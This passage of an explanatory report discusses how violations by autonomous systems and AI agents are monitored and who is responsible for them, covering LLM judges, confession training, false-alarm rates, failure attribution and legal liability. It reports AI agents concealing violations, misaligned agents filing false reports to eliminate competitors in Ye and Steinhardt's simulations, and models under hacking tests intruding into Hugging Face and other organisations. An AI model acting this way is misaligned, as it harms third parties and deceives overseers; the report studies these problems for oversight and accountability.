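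Writing the rules by hand is slow, and somebody has to revise them whenever the law changes. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a language model for much of this work in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and built a taxonomy of traffic situations with 227 categories, such as T-intersections and types of road marking. The model must identify the categories that apply to each provision. They compared several ways of using the same small model, Qwen3-8B. In the table, recall is the share of applicable categories that the model found, and precision is the share of its answers that were correct.

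| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 95.6% | 19.3% |
| Letting it look up passages in an official guide | 92.5% | 39.7% |
| Training it further on labelled provisions | 39.0% | 87.3% |
| Adding a learned prompt for each category | 95.3% | 76.3% |

When Jian and colleagues prompted the model directly, it made unwarranted assumptions. For instance, it often matched provisions that mentioned traffic lights to intersections, even if they did not mention intersections. The researchers' own method, in the last row, is much better but still gets about one answer in four wrong. These errors are about where a provision applies, which a monitor must decide before it checks the car's conduct. A monitor that misjudges whether the rules for roadworks apply will report false violations or miss real ones.

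Jian and colleagues also had the model turn the applicable provisions into specific requirements, such as a ban on parking in a work zone. They tested this on 896 distinct combinations of road features from a dataset of 5,897 traffic scenarios. They have since run the system on board cars in field tests as a real-time monitor.

### Recorders

A recorder keeps evidence for someone else to check. California requires sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, covering every function the driving system controls. The California DMV also requires the data to be readable with a commercially available tool, so investigators do not depend entirely on the manufacturer's software.

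This recorder is a very limited way to detect violations in general. It is required to store data only when there is a collision, so an illegal U-turn on an empty road and a lawful one can leave the same evidence, like the cars at 60 and 70. Thirty seconds of data is also too little to check compliance with some norms. The recording may show that a robotaxi hit a fire engine inside a closed zone, but not whether the car entered the zone before or after the official closed it.

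Other records supply some of the missing information. A company that applies to deploy driverless cars in California must report its collisions on public roads during the previous year, along with certain braking events and any time a car became immobilised. A braking event need not involve a violation, but officials can investigate a junction where many occur. Police notices to the company also record some of the violations that officers happen to see.

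### Language models as judges

Many norms are too vague or too numerous to write in temporal logic, so researchers have used language models to judge conduct directly. In an early pilot study in 2024, He and colleagues gave three models simulated household stories and a fixed list of ten norms, then compared the models' judgements of whether a norm had been violated with human judgements.

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026), which also describes that pilot, extends the test to pictures. The five norms included knocking before entering a room and not littering in a park. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six short stories for each norm and turned each story into a four-panel comic strip. Somebody obeys the norm in two of the six stories and violates it in the other four, with bystander reactions ranging from none to a scolding.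 Five models answered eight questions about each story, and two of the researchers set the correct answers.

On average, the models answered 95.33% of the questions correctly for text and 83.58% for pictures. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% and 92.5%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92% and 76.66%. The hardest stories were those in which a bystander also punishes others for failing to punish the violator. Median accuracy on these was 75% over text and pictures. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The stories are easier than real evidence because their writer chose the details to illustrate a particular norm. A camera in a park records many irrelevant details and may miss the moment the cup hits the ground.

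Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, used language models to look for violations of different countries' social norms in open-ended conversation, which is closer to how people use chatbots. They generated 40 prompts for each norm and collected the chatbots' replies. One model then selected the norms relevant to each prompt, and another judged whether the reply violated them. The judging models found violations of norms for how an AI system should treat its user in 22–23% of cases for Gemini 2 Flash, 11–12% for GPT-4o and 5–6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

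Cheng and colleagues present these rates as a demonstration and have not yet checked the judges against human experts. Until someone does, the rates could reflect the judges' mistakes as well as the chatbot's violations. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies would produce a violation rate of about 5% for a chatbot that never violated a norm.

### Self-report

A software agent may be the only source of information about its own violation, and OpenAI has worked on training models to confess.

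A confession is usually stronger evidence than a denial, because an agent seldom has a reason to admit to something it did not do but may have several reasons to stay silent. Suppose that an agent violates a norm in 100 of 10,000 tasks, confesses to 80 of these violations and never confesses falsely. Among the 9,920 tasks without a confession, 20 violations remain, which reduces the rate from one in 100 to about one in 500. However, the operator can know the confession rate only by checking a sample of tasks in some other way. The rate may also differ between kinds of violation, and an agent that deliberately conceals a violation is the least likely to confess.

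Whether an agent admits a violation also depends on the consequences of admitting it. If a developer lowers the agent's training score each time it admits one, the training rewards silence. Scoring the honesty of the report separately from the original task avoids this, although the developer still needs independent evidence to tell which reports are honest.

An honest agent can also be wrong. If it misunderstood its user's instructions, it may report that it followed them. Self-report is therefore most useful for violations the agent had the information to recognise, and it works best alongside a log the agent cannot alter.

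### Why most alarms can be false

When violations are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low, as with the robotaxi that sped for medical emergencies. Suppose robotaxis make 10,000 trips, and 1% of them include a violation. A monitor that flags 90% of those trips and 5% of the others would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
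|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of 585 flags, only 90 are real, or about 15%. The false alarms outnumber the real ones because there are 99 times as many lawful trips for the monitor to get wrong. In general, if b is the share of trips with a violation, t the share of violations the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

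share of flags that are real = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

The monitor is right about 94.95% of all trips, which is nearly the average accuracy of the language models on Chowdhury and colleagues' text stories. But two-thirds of those stories contained a violation. If two-thirds of the robotaxi trips did too, about 97% of the monitor's flags would be real. An accuracy figure from a balanced test therefore says little about how far to trust an alarm on the road. (A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 99% of the trips.)

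Catching more violations would barely raise the share of flags that are real. If the monitor caught all 100, about 17% of its 595 flags would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise the share to about 65%. Checking every flag a second time, with the same error rates, would keep 81 of the 90 real flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining flags would be real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Two programs that rely on the same blurred camera image will probably both be wrong about it.

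An operator that fined or shut down a car after every flag would therefore be wrong in most cases. With numbers like these, a flag justifies a closer look and, if the possible harm is serious, a temporary precaution.

### When agents report one another

Checking every action takes a lot of resources when thousands of software agents from different operators share a platform. The platform can instead let agents report one another, as people report posts on social media. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in simulations and found that some agents used the reports to get rid of competitors.

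Ye and Steinhardt built three environments. In the marketing environment, agents advertise products and earn a reward for each vote from 64 simulated users. In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answer the same request and simulated users choose the better answer. In the fishing environment, agents share a lake whose fish stock can collapse if they catch too much. Ye and Steinhardt adapted the norms from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, with 4 to 20 agents in the fishing environment and 16 to 64 in the other two.

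Half the agents were misaligned, meaning disposed to break the norms. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of these by further training a language model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to advertising, fishing or reporting. They gave other agents one of three prompts. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs, another hinted at abusing the reports, and the third explicitly told the agent to abuse them. The well-behaved agents had either further training on good advice and secure code or a friendly prompt.

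At first the platform removed any agent that another agent had reported, and the removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. The further-trained misaligned agents broke the norms much more often than the well-behaved ones, for example by inventing product claims. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they also filed a much higher proportion of false reports, though nobody had trained or told them to. As a result, well-behaved agents disappeared from these environments almost as fast as misaligned ones.

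The same agents reported mostly real violations in the fishing environment. Ye and Steinhardt think the difference is strategic, because an advertiser gains from removing any competitor, even one that obeys the rules, while a fisher gains most from removing those who take too many fish. Some misaligned agents, but no well-behaved ones, wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to eliminate competitors. Agents can have this motive without writing it down, so counting such remarks would underestimate the problem. Even in the fishing environment, agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

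Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms for handling reports:

| Mechanism | What the platform does with a report |
|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the reported agent |
| Checked | Has a small language model examine the reported agent's recent actions, and removes the agent if the model finds a clear violation |
| Backfire | Checks in the same way, but removes the reporter if the check rejects the report |
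| RepVote | Weights each report by the reporter's reputation, and checks only when the reports against an agent add up to at least 2/3 |
| EscRepVote | Works like RepVote, but takes away more reputation for each further false report |

In RepVote, an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has the reputation

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts at 2/3, so a single report from it triggers a check. EscRepVote replaces f with a penalty that grows each time:

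ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

With a penalty factor of k = 3, an agent's reputation falls from 2/3 to 2/(3 + 3) = 1/3 after one false report and to 2/(3 + 9) = 1/6 after two. It then takes four reports of that weight to trigger a check, and the agent needs 18 confirmed reports to return to 2/3. Under RepVote, its reputation after two false reports would be 2/5, and four confirmed reports would restore it. If an agent keeps filing reports and half of them are false, the growing penalty keeps lowering its reputation, whereas the same penalty for every false report would let it level off, at 1/4 for k = 3.

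Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by comparing the share of violators it removed with the share of compliant agents it removed during the simulation. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. They tested 12 settings, combining the three environments with four kinds of misaligned agent, and ran each setting eight times. The table gives the scores for the further-trained agents and each mechanism's worst score in any setting.

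| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbot | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in eight it needed less checking than the Checked mechanism. Backfire did best in all three environments when misaligned agents were explicitly told to abuse the reports, because they kept filing false reports and the platform removed them for it. But Backfire also removed well-behaved agents that had made an honest mistake or whose correct report the small model had wrongly rejected. Under EscRepVote, a false report only makes the reporter's later reports count for less. A platform that does not know what kind of misaligned agents to expect would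 do better with EscRepVote.

The experiment has important limits. Ye and Steinhardt sorted agents into good and bad, whereas real agents may be careless in one task and reliable in the next. The only penalty was removal, and nobody in the simulation tried to mislead the model that checked the reports. The figures also depend on another language model's labels for which agents had violated a norm. These labels matched those of a more expensive judge for 81–89% of agents and tended to miss violations, so some of the reports that Ye and Steinhardt counted as false may have been correct.

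The proportion of misaligned agents also matters, for the same reason that most of the robotaxi alarms were false. When half of all agents are misaligned, a report has a good chance of naming a violator. If only one in a hundred were, honest mistakes would make up a much larger share of the false reports.

Over a long period, EscRepVote would also heavily penalize agents that report often and are usually right. Suppose 95% of an agent's reports are correct and k = 3. After 100 reports, its reputation is about 0.68, slightly above its starting value. After 400 reports, it has made 20 mistakes, the last penalized 20 times as heavily as the first, and its reputation is about 0.38. One report from this agent would no longer trigger a check, although one from a newcomer would. This hardly matters in 15 rounds, but a platform that runs for years would have to let old mistakes expire.

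## Tracing a violation to its causes and to those responsible

Once a monitor has confirmed a violation, somebody has to work out who was responsible for it. Suppose a company uses software agents to pay its suppliers. Three of the agents can approve payments, and a payment goes out once two have approved it. A fraudster sends a fake invoice for $40,000, all three agents approve it, and the company loses the money.

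Who is responsible for the loss depends on what "responsible" means. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, distinguish several senses, some of which go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means having brought about the outcome, as the fraudster and the approving agents did. Role responsibility is forward-looking and means having a job to do, as when Alice is responsible for transport to a picnic and Bob for the food. At the company, one approving agent might have the job of comparing the bank details on each invoice with the supplier's file. If it fails to do so, it is accountable, meaning that it, or someone on its behalf, has to answer for the failure.

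Blameworthiness also requires knowledge. A child playing with a pistol may cause her father's death without knowing what a pistol can do. But legal liability does not always require blame.

In a single case, a party can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. An agent that never compared the bank details failed in its role, even if the payment would have gone out anyway. The finance director may be accountable for the payment system without having seen the invoice.

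### Degree of responsibility

Under the simplest, counterfactual test of causation, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This test fails for the fake invoice because any two of the three agents' approvals were enough for payment. If any one agent had refused, the payment would still have gone out, so by this test none of the approvals caused it, although it could not have gone out without approvals.

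Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by allowing the investigator to change other facts first. An approval is a cause of the payment if both occurred and if, after some change to the other facts, the payment would depend on that approval. (A further condition ensures that the approval makes the difference, rather than the other changes.) The degree of responsibility is

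1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent. An agent that is not a cause has degree 0.

Agents A, B and C all approved the payment. If only A had refused, the other two approvals would still have been enough for the payment to go out. If B had refused, the approvals of A and C would also have been enough, but the payment would have stopped if A had then refused as well. The payment therefore depends on A after one other change, B's refusal, so k = 1 and A's degree is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for B and for C.

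In general, if n agents approve a payment that needs m approvals, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/(n − m + 1). Chockler and Halpern's example is an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Six votes would have been enough, so each voter's degree is 1/(11 − 6 + 1) = 1/6. If the result had been 6–5, each of the winner's voters would have had a degree of 1.

The result depends on how much detail the investigator's model contains. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. If the model records only who threw a rock, both throws are causes. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the outcome depends on her throw only after the investigator removes Billy's, and Billy's degree is 0. Similarly,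 if two software agents each send a command to delete the same file, an investigator needs a log of which command deleted it.

So far the calculation assumes that the investigator knows all the relevant facts. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent could expect to have, given what it knew before it acted:

blame = Σ Pr(s) × degree(s).

Here s ranges over the situations the agent considered possible, and Pr(s) is the probability it gave to each. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, only one has live bullets, and none knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

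In the payment example, suppose A thought there was a 2% chance that the invoice was fake, and expected B and C to approve it. A's blame for paying a fraudster is then 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01. But Chockler and Halpern point out that in legal arguments, what people should have known may matter more than what they knew. If checking the supplier's file would have raised A's estimate to 90%, and checking it was A's job, A's blame is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45.

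### What the number leaves out

The three halves add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of the loss. Equal degrees can also hide differences between agents. Suppose a payment goes out if a senior agent approves it or two junior agents do, and all three approve. Each again has a degree of 1/2. But stopping the payment would have required the senior agent and one junior to refuse. The senior agent is in both pairs that could have done this, while each junior is in only one.

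*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the degree for ignoring this, using an abstract case with the same structure. It proposes the Shapley value, which averages over every order in which the agents might join a group. In four of the six orders, the senior agent's refusal makes the group able to stop the payment, so the senior agent gets 4/6 and each junior gets 1/6. These numbers do add up to 1, so they are better suited to comparing agents within one case. Chockler and Halpern's degree allows comparisons between cases, such as a close election and a landslide.

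Adding approvers lowers each agent's degree of responsibility. If ten agents approve a payment that needs two approvals, each has a degree of 1/9. Yazdanpanah and colleagues see a use for this in design, because a system is more resilient if no single agent has full responsibility for a task. In this case, however, the extra approvers make it easier for a fraudulent payment to get through, so it would be unreasonable for the company to excuse its agents because it had eight more of them than the rule required.

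The degree also ignores duty and control. Suppose A had the job of comparing bank details and skipped it. B only had to check that the budget covered the sum, and did so correctly. C's instructions required it to approve any invoice under $50,000. All three have a degree of 1/2, but only A failed at its job, and C had no real choice. The calculation leaves out the person who wrote C's instructions unless the investigator adds that person's decision to the model.

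Chockler and Halpern accept such limits and deliberately leave out intentions and the agent's alternatives, though they think moral judgement needs both. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) reviews a refined definition that considers how normal an event was, since this affects what people call a cause. That definition would help to distinguish A's skipped check from B's routine approval, but it would not show whether the company should have given such checks to a software agent.

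### Finding the faulty step in a team of agents

Calculating a degree requires knowing what each agent did, and a team of software agents can leave a log of hundreds of steps. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find the fault in such logs. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents that had tried to answer real-world questions, for example by browsing the web. Three experts labelled each failure with the agent and the step at fault.

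By their definition, an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and the earliest decisive error counts as the fault. This is the simple counterfactual test, with k = 0. If three agents independently approve a fake invoice and two approvals are enough, correcting one approval does not stop the payment, so none of the approvals is decisive. Choosing the earliest error also favours naming the agent that introduced a mistake over the agent whose job was to catch it, so the result is more informative about causes than about roles.

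In 2025, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. The task was also hard for people. The three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the labels, and each was at first unsure about 15–30% of their own.

Newer methods follow information as it passes between agents. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) links each step to the later steps that used its output. A model then looks for steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces where each suspected error came from and what it affected. Finally, the model assesses whether a correct action was possible at each of these steps and whether it would have made the task succeed.

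In one log, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent used the table to compare two rankings but left out one of its films, *Demon Slayer*, so the team's final count at step 19 was five instead of six. Deng and colleagues' method correctly traced the error to step 16. A reader who looked only for the first wrong answer would have stopped at step 19.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) similarly works backwards from the final result, but uses simple rules to find links between steps, such as a number or phrase that recurs in several of them. The model then reads in detail only the steps that matter, so the method needs much less computation.

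Two other benchmarks show how much the results depend on the kind of failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. In one of them, an agent planning a trip treated the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. A later check corrected a different part of the budget but left this mistake in place. Who&When Pro contains artificial failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run if it then failed, so they knew exactly where the fault was.

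| Failures | Source of the result | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (natural) | Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When (natural) | Luo and colleagues, with the correct answers supplied | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When (natural) | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| LongRCA (natural, long) | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Who&When Pro (artificial, sample of 300) | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

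Better models account for part of the progress since 2025. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models with direct prompts and no special method. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the longer Who&When logs tested and 66.7% of the shorter ones, but found the right step in only 35.7% of the longer logs and 50.8% of the shorter ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used an older model with a more elaborate method and found a similar gap on the longer logs, with 74.1% for the agent and 32.8% for the step. An agent may act many times in a long log, so naming the agent is much easier than finding the step where it made the mistake.

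Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the fault than their answers reveal. When they asked Qwen 7B directly, it identified the correct step in 12.7% of the shorter logs. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations identified it in 47.6%. They trained the classifier on labelled failures, so part of the gain may come from learning what faults in this benchmark look like.

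The figures for LongRCA are low partly because the question is difficult. When two people independently labelled the same failure, they agreed on the agent's role in 66.1% of cases and on the exact step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of cases, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts reviewed the disagreements before settling the labels, but a program can hardly be expected to match those labels every time. Still, always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have been right in 40.3% of cases, so 51.1% is a modest achievement.

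The high figures for artificial failures overstate how well these methods work. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the right step in 90.9% of the artificial failures in Who&When Pro, but in only 27.1% of 218 natural failures from another benchmark. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) explain how such a gap can arise. In all but one of a group of 311 artificial failures, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, is therefore right 99.7% of the time in this group.

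Xu and Gao then trained language models on the labels from this group. The models scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. A company that trained its own fault-finder on inserted errors could run into the same problem and blame the wrong agent in a real incident.

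Current methods can help an engineer decide where to start reading, but they are too unreliable to justify a sanction on their own. They also identify only agents that appear in the log. In LongRCA, for example, the answer must be one of the recorded roles, so it can never be the person who wrote the agents' instructions. These benchmarks all concern failed tasks, but an agent can also break a norm while completing its task. A tool for tracing violations would therefore have to identify which correction would have prevented the breach.

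### The responsibility gap

Even a perfect log may not identify anyone who deserves blame. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a good care home where robots help residents to stand, adapting their pressure and speed to each person. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists. The developers had worked with physical therapists to make the robot safe, and the manager had no reason to expect the accident.

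Some philosophers think that such cases leave a responsibility gap. Porter traces the argument to Matthias (2004) and Sparrow (2007). It runs as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and enough knowledge of what it would do.
2. Nobody had enough control over, or knowledge of, what the robot did to Tom.
3. The robot is not the kind of thing that can be morally responsible.
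4. So nobody is morally responsible for Tom's injury.

**Does responsibility need control and knowledge at the time?** A driver who falls asleep has no control when her car leaves the road, but she is still responsible if she chose to drive while exhausted. Porter argues that people who delegate a task to an autonomous system are similarly responsible. They gave up control on purpose, so the results are attributable to them, even if they could neither foresee nor prevent the harm. In the care home, this applies to David, who put the robot to work, and to the people who designed and approved it for such work.

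Porter separates this attributability from blame. Those who delegated are blameworthy if they were negligent, if they considered only the likelihood and severity of harm and ignored other moral values, or if the robot's purpose did not justify the risk. Sparing staff from heavy lifting while helping residents to stand may well justify a small risk, but a robot that lifts residents faster so that the home can dismiss its night staff is harder to defend.

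A defender of the gap can reply that blame was what seemed to be missing, and that if David and the developers acted well, Porter's account makes the injury attributable to them but gives nobody a reason to blame them. The reply is correct, but it makes the gap much less worrying, because we should expect no blame when nobody has done anything wrong. Tom can still reasonably demand an explanation and help with his injury from those who decided to use the robot.

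Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021) accept in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* that developers cannot fully predict what a complex robot will do. But developers control how much they test it and how clearly they explain its limits to buyers and users. In 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Its designers may not have thought of people sleeping on floors, which is more common in Asia than in Europe or America. A test in a typical Korean home, or a warning to the owner, might have prevented the accident.

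Smart and colleagues identify four failures to look for: the developer did not explain what the sensors might miss, someone mistranslated the buyer's wishes into software, a necessary test was missing, or the user received no adequate warning. Each is something a person did or failed to do before the accident, so an investigator can find it even if nobody could have predicted the robot's exact movement.

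No set of tests is complete, and once a problem has occurred, someone can always describe a test that would have revealed it. Even if the developers had tested the care home's robot with fifty kinds of background noise, a fifty-first might have caused the injury. Smart and colleagues expect automated systems to keep surprising people, and Porter concludes that the premise about control and knowledge is true in some cases of unforeseen harm. But developers often know that a type of failure will occur without knowing when. A company that runs a thousand robotaxis can be nearly certain that one of them will miss a sign this year, and it can prepare for that.

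**Could the machine be responsible?** Porter thinks that today's systems are not moral agents, but that future ones might learn to act out of concern for others. They would then bear a small share of the responsibility, alongside the people who delegated to them. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that society might come to treat software agents first as artefacts, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals. For now, blaming the agent lets the company point to a culprit that cannot pay, apologise or explain itself in a way others can check.

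The argument also depends on an ambiguity in "responsible". If the word means "blameworthy", the premise about control and knowledge is plausible, but the conclusion is only that some injuries are nobody's fault. If it means "accountable", the conclusion would be alarming, but the premise is false. A finance director is accountable for payments she never saw, and a hospital is accountable for treatment its managers could not have carried out themselves.

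Yazdanpanah and colleagues use "responsibility gap" for a different problem, in which a group is responsible but it is unclear what each member is responsible for. This problem may be more common in practice. A software agent can combine one company's model with another's tools and a third's instructions, and each company can plausibly blame the others. Better records and clearer roles would help here, but no record could identify a culprit in Tom's case.

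### Blaming the nearest human

People looking for someone to blame can also settle on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the human closest to the machine takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

Another of Porter's invented cases shows how this might happen. Jacinta is travelling in a self-driving car on a tree-lined street. A child runs into the road, and the trees' striped shadows delay the car's sensors. The car then signals Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and the car hits the child.

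Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does not protect Jacinta. If the model includes the possibility that she brakes in time, the collision depends on her not braking, so k = 0 and her degree is 1. The engineers who chose the sensors also have a degree of 1 if a better sensor would have prevented the collision, but they are far away and she was in the car. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. If so, people may hold someone in Jacinta's position fully responsible merely because they can imagine her braking. An investigator should include only actions that were really open to her, which rules out braking in time if she needed eight seconds and had three.

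Supervisors can also lose control because, as Porter notes, people find it hard to concentrate on a machine for long periods and tend to overestimate its accuracy. Overreliance on automated features contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 in 2013, which killed three people. A supervisor who stops paying attention may be at fault, but a company is also at fault if it knows about these tendencies and its safety plan depends on supervisors overcoming them.

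Sometimes the nearest human has made a real mistake. Joshua Brown died in 2016 when his Tesla crashed with its Autopilot system on. Smart and colleagues consider the crash partly his fault, because he was watching a film, and partly the fault of a sensor system that mistook a truck for a cloud. His inattention does not reduce the designers' responsibility because, as with the three approving agents, responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided up.

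Burgess gives a simple rule for tracing responsibility through a chain of people and programs. Whoever receives an input is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused. The company that builds an agent is therefore responsible for acting on a language model's advice, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. The rule is a useful answer to a company that blames its model's supplier for an action its own software carried out. It would also have led the investigator of the fake invoice to check the approvals before checking the invoice reader.

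But Burgess also gives the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain, which can lead to the moral crumple zone. He warns against looking for a human scapegoat and admits that people often accept terms and conditions with little thought. His rule is fair only if the person could really have refused. Suppose the company that paid the fake invoice now has an employee confirm every payment, and she receives 600 in an eight-hour day. She has 48 seconds for each, too little to call a supplier or check a contract. If another fake invoice gets through, her name will be on the approval, even though the decision that mattered was the company's choice to give her 600 payments a day.

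## Who is liable in law and who pays

Anyone who loses money through an autonomous system will look for a party that has a legal duty to compensate them and the money to do it. An employee who confirms 600 payments a day may have to explain a fraudulent one, but she is unlikely to be able to repay it. The main legal routes to compensation are negligence, product liability, liability for those who act on one's behalf, and statutes that forbid certain intentional conduct. The intrusions that AI developers disclosed in 2026 are a good case for assessing these routes, because the victims had no contract with anyone about the tests and nobody had told the models to attack them.

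### The intrusions of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had carried out about 17,000 actions in its systems with little or no human direction. Days later OpenAI confirmed that the intruder was a group of its own models, which it had been testing for their ability to hack (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. OpenAI has since notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

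The harm to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the models accessed was five datasets, apparently related to security tests. Most of the company's losses therefore probably came from investigating the intrusion and securing its systems. Its chief executive has said he does not plan to sue, according to the Cyprus Mail, but other victims might.

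### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss. She does not have to prove that anyone meant to harm her. The legal experts the Cyprus Mail consulted expect most civil suits over AI intrusions to be negligence claims.

A developer will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, but courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Even if nobody at OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in the second week of July, a company that tests models for their ability to hack can foresee that they might hack somebody. The argument also weakens with each incident that developers disclose.

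In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. A defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a more secure test environment costs $200,000 and that an escape would cost outsiders $5 million. If the developer reasonably puts the chance of an escape at 2%, the expected loss is $100,000 and it need not pay for the better environment. If other companies' disclosures raise a reasonable estimate to 10%, the expected loss is $500,000 and leaving out the precaution is negligent. For a new model, however, nobody has good figures for P or L, so each side can find an expert whose estimate supports its case.

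The developer also holds most of the evidence, including the test logs and any internal warnings. Many American courts refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which could exclude most of what Hugging Face spent. If customers sued Hugging Face for weak security, it could bring a claim against OpenAI, much as a shop sued over a faulty product can bring one against the manufacturer.

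### Product liability

In strict product liability, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which put it outside these rules, but this is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let several claims about the product's design proceed. According to a summary on Mondaq, the court did not decide whether the design was defective.

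A defect is hard to define in a product that chooses its own actions. A toaster that catches fire is plainly defective, but a software agent that deletes the wrong folder may be working as designed, since people buy agents to make such choices. In many American states, the claimant has to show that a safer design was feasible. This is difficult if the alternative is a differently trained model, whose behaviour would also be uncertain, but much easier if it is a simple limit, such as requiring confirmation before any deletion.

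Some bills would reintroduce a negligence standard without calling it negligence. One ground for liability in the AI LEAD Act is a developer's failure to use reasonable care in designing the product, according to the Senate text on congress.wiki. By contrast, law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

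Existing product liability law would probably help Hugging Face very little. It applies to those who sell or distribute a product, but OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model used only internally. Product liability also mainly covers injury and property damage, not the cost of an investigation.

### Liability for a helper

If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, the driver's employer must usually compensate the cyclist, even if it chose and trained the driver well. Clara Smith tried to formalise this kind of liability for systems of software agents in the 2012 workshop proceedings edited by Boissier and colleagues. She called it reflex responsibility and based its conditions mainly on Italian law and the Argentine law of the time.

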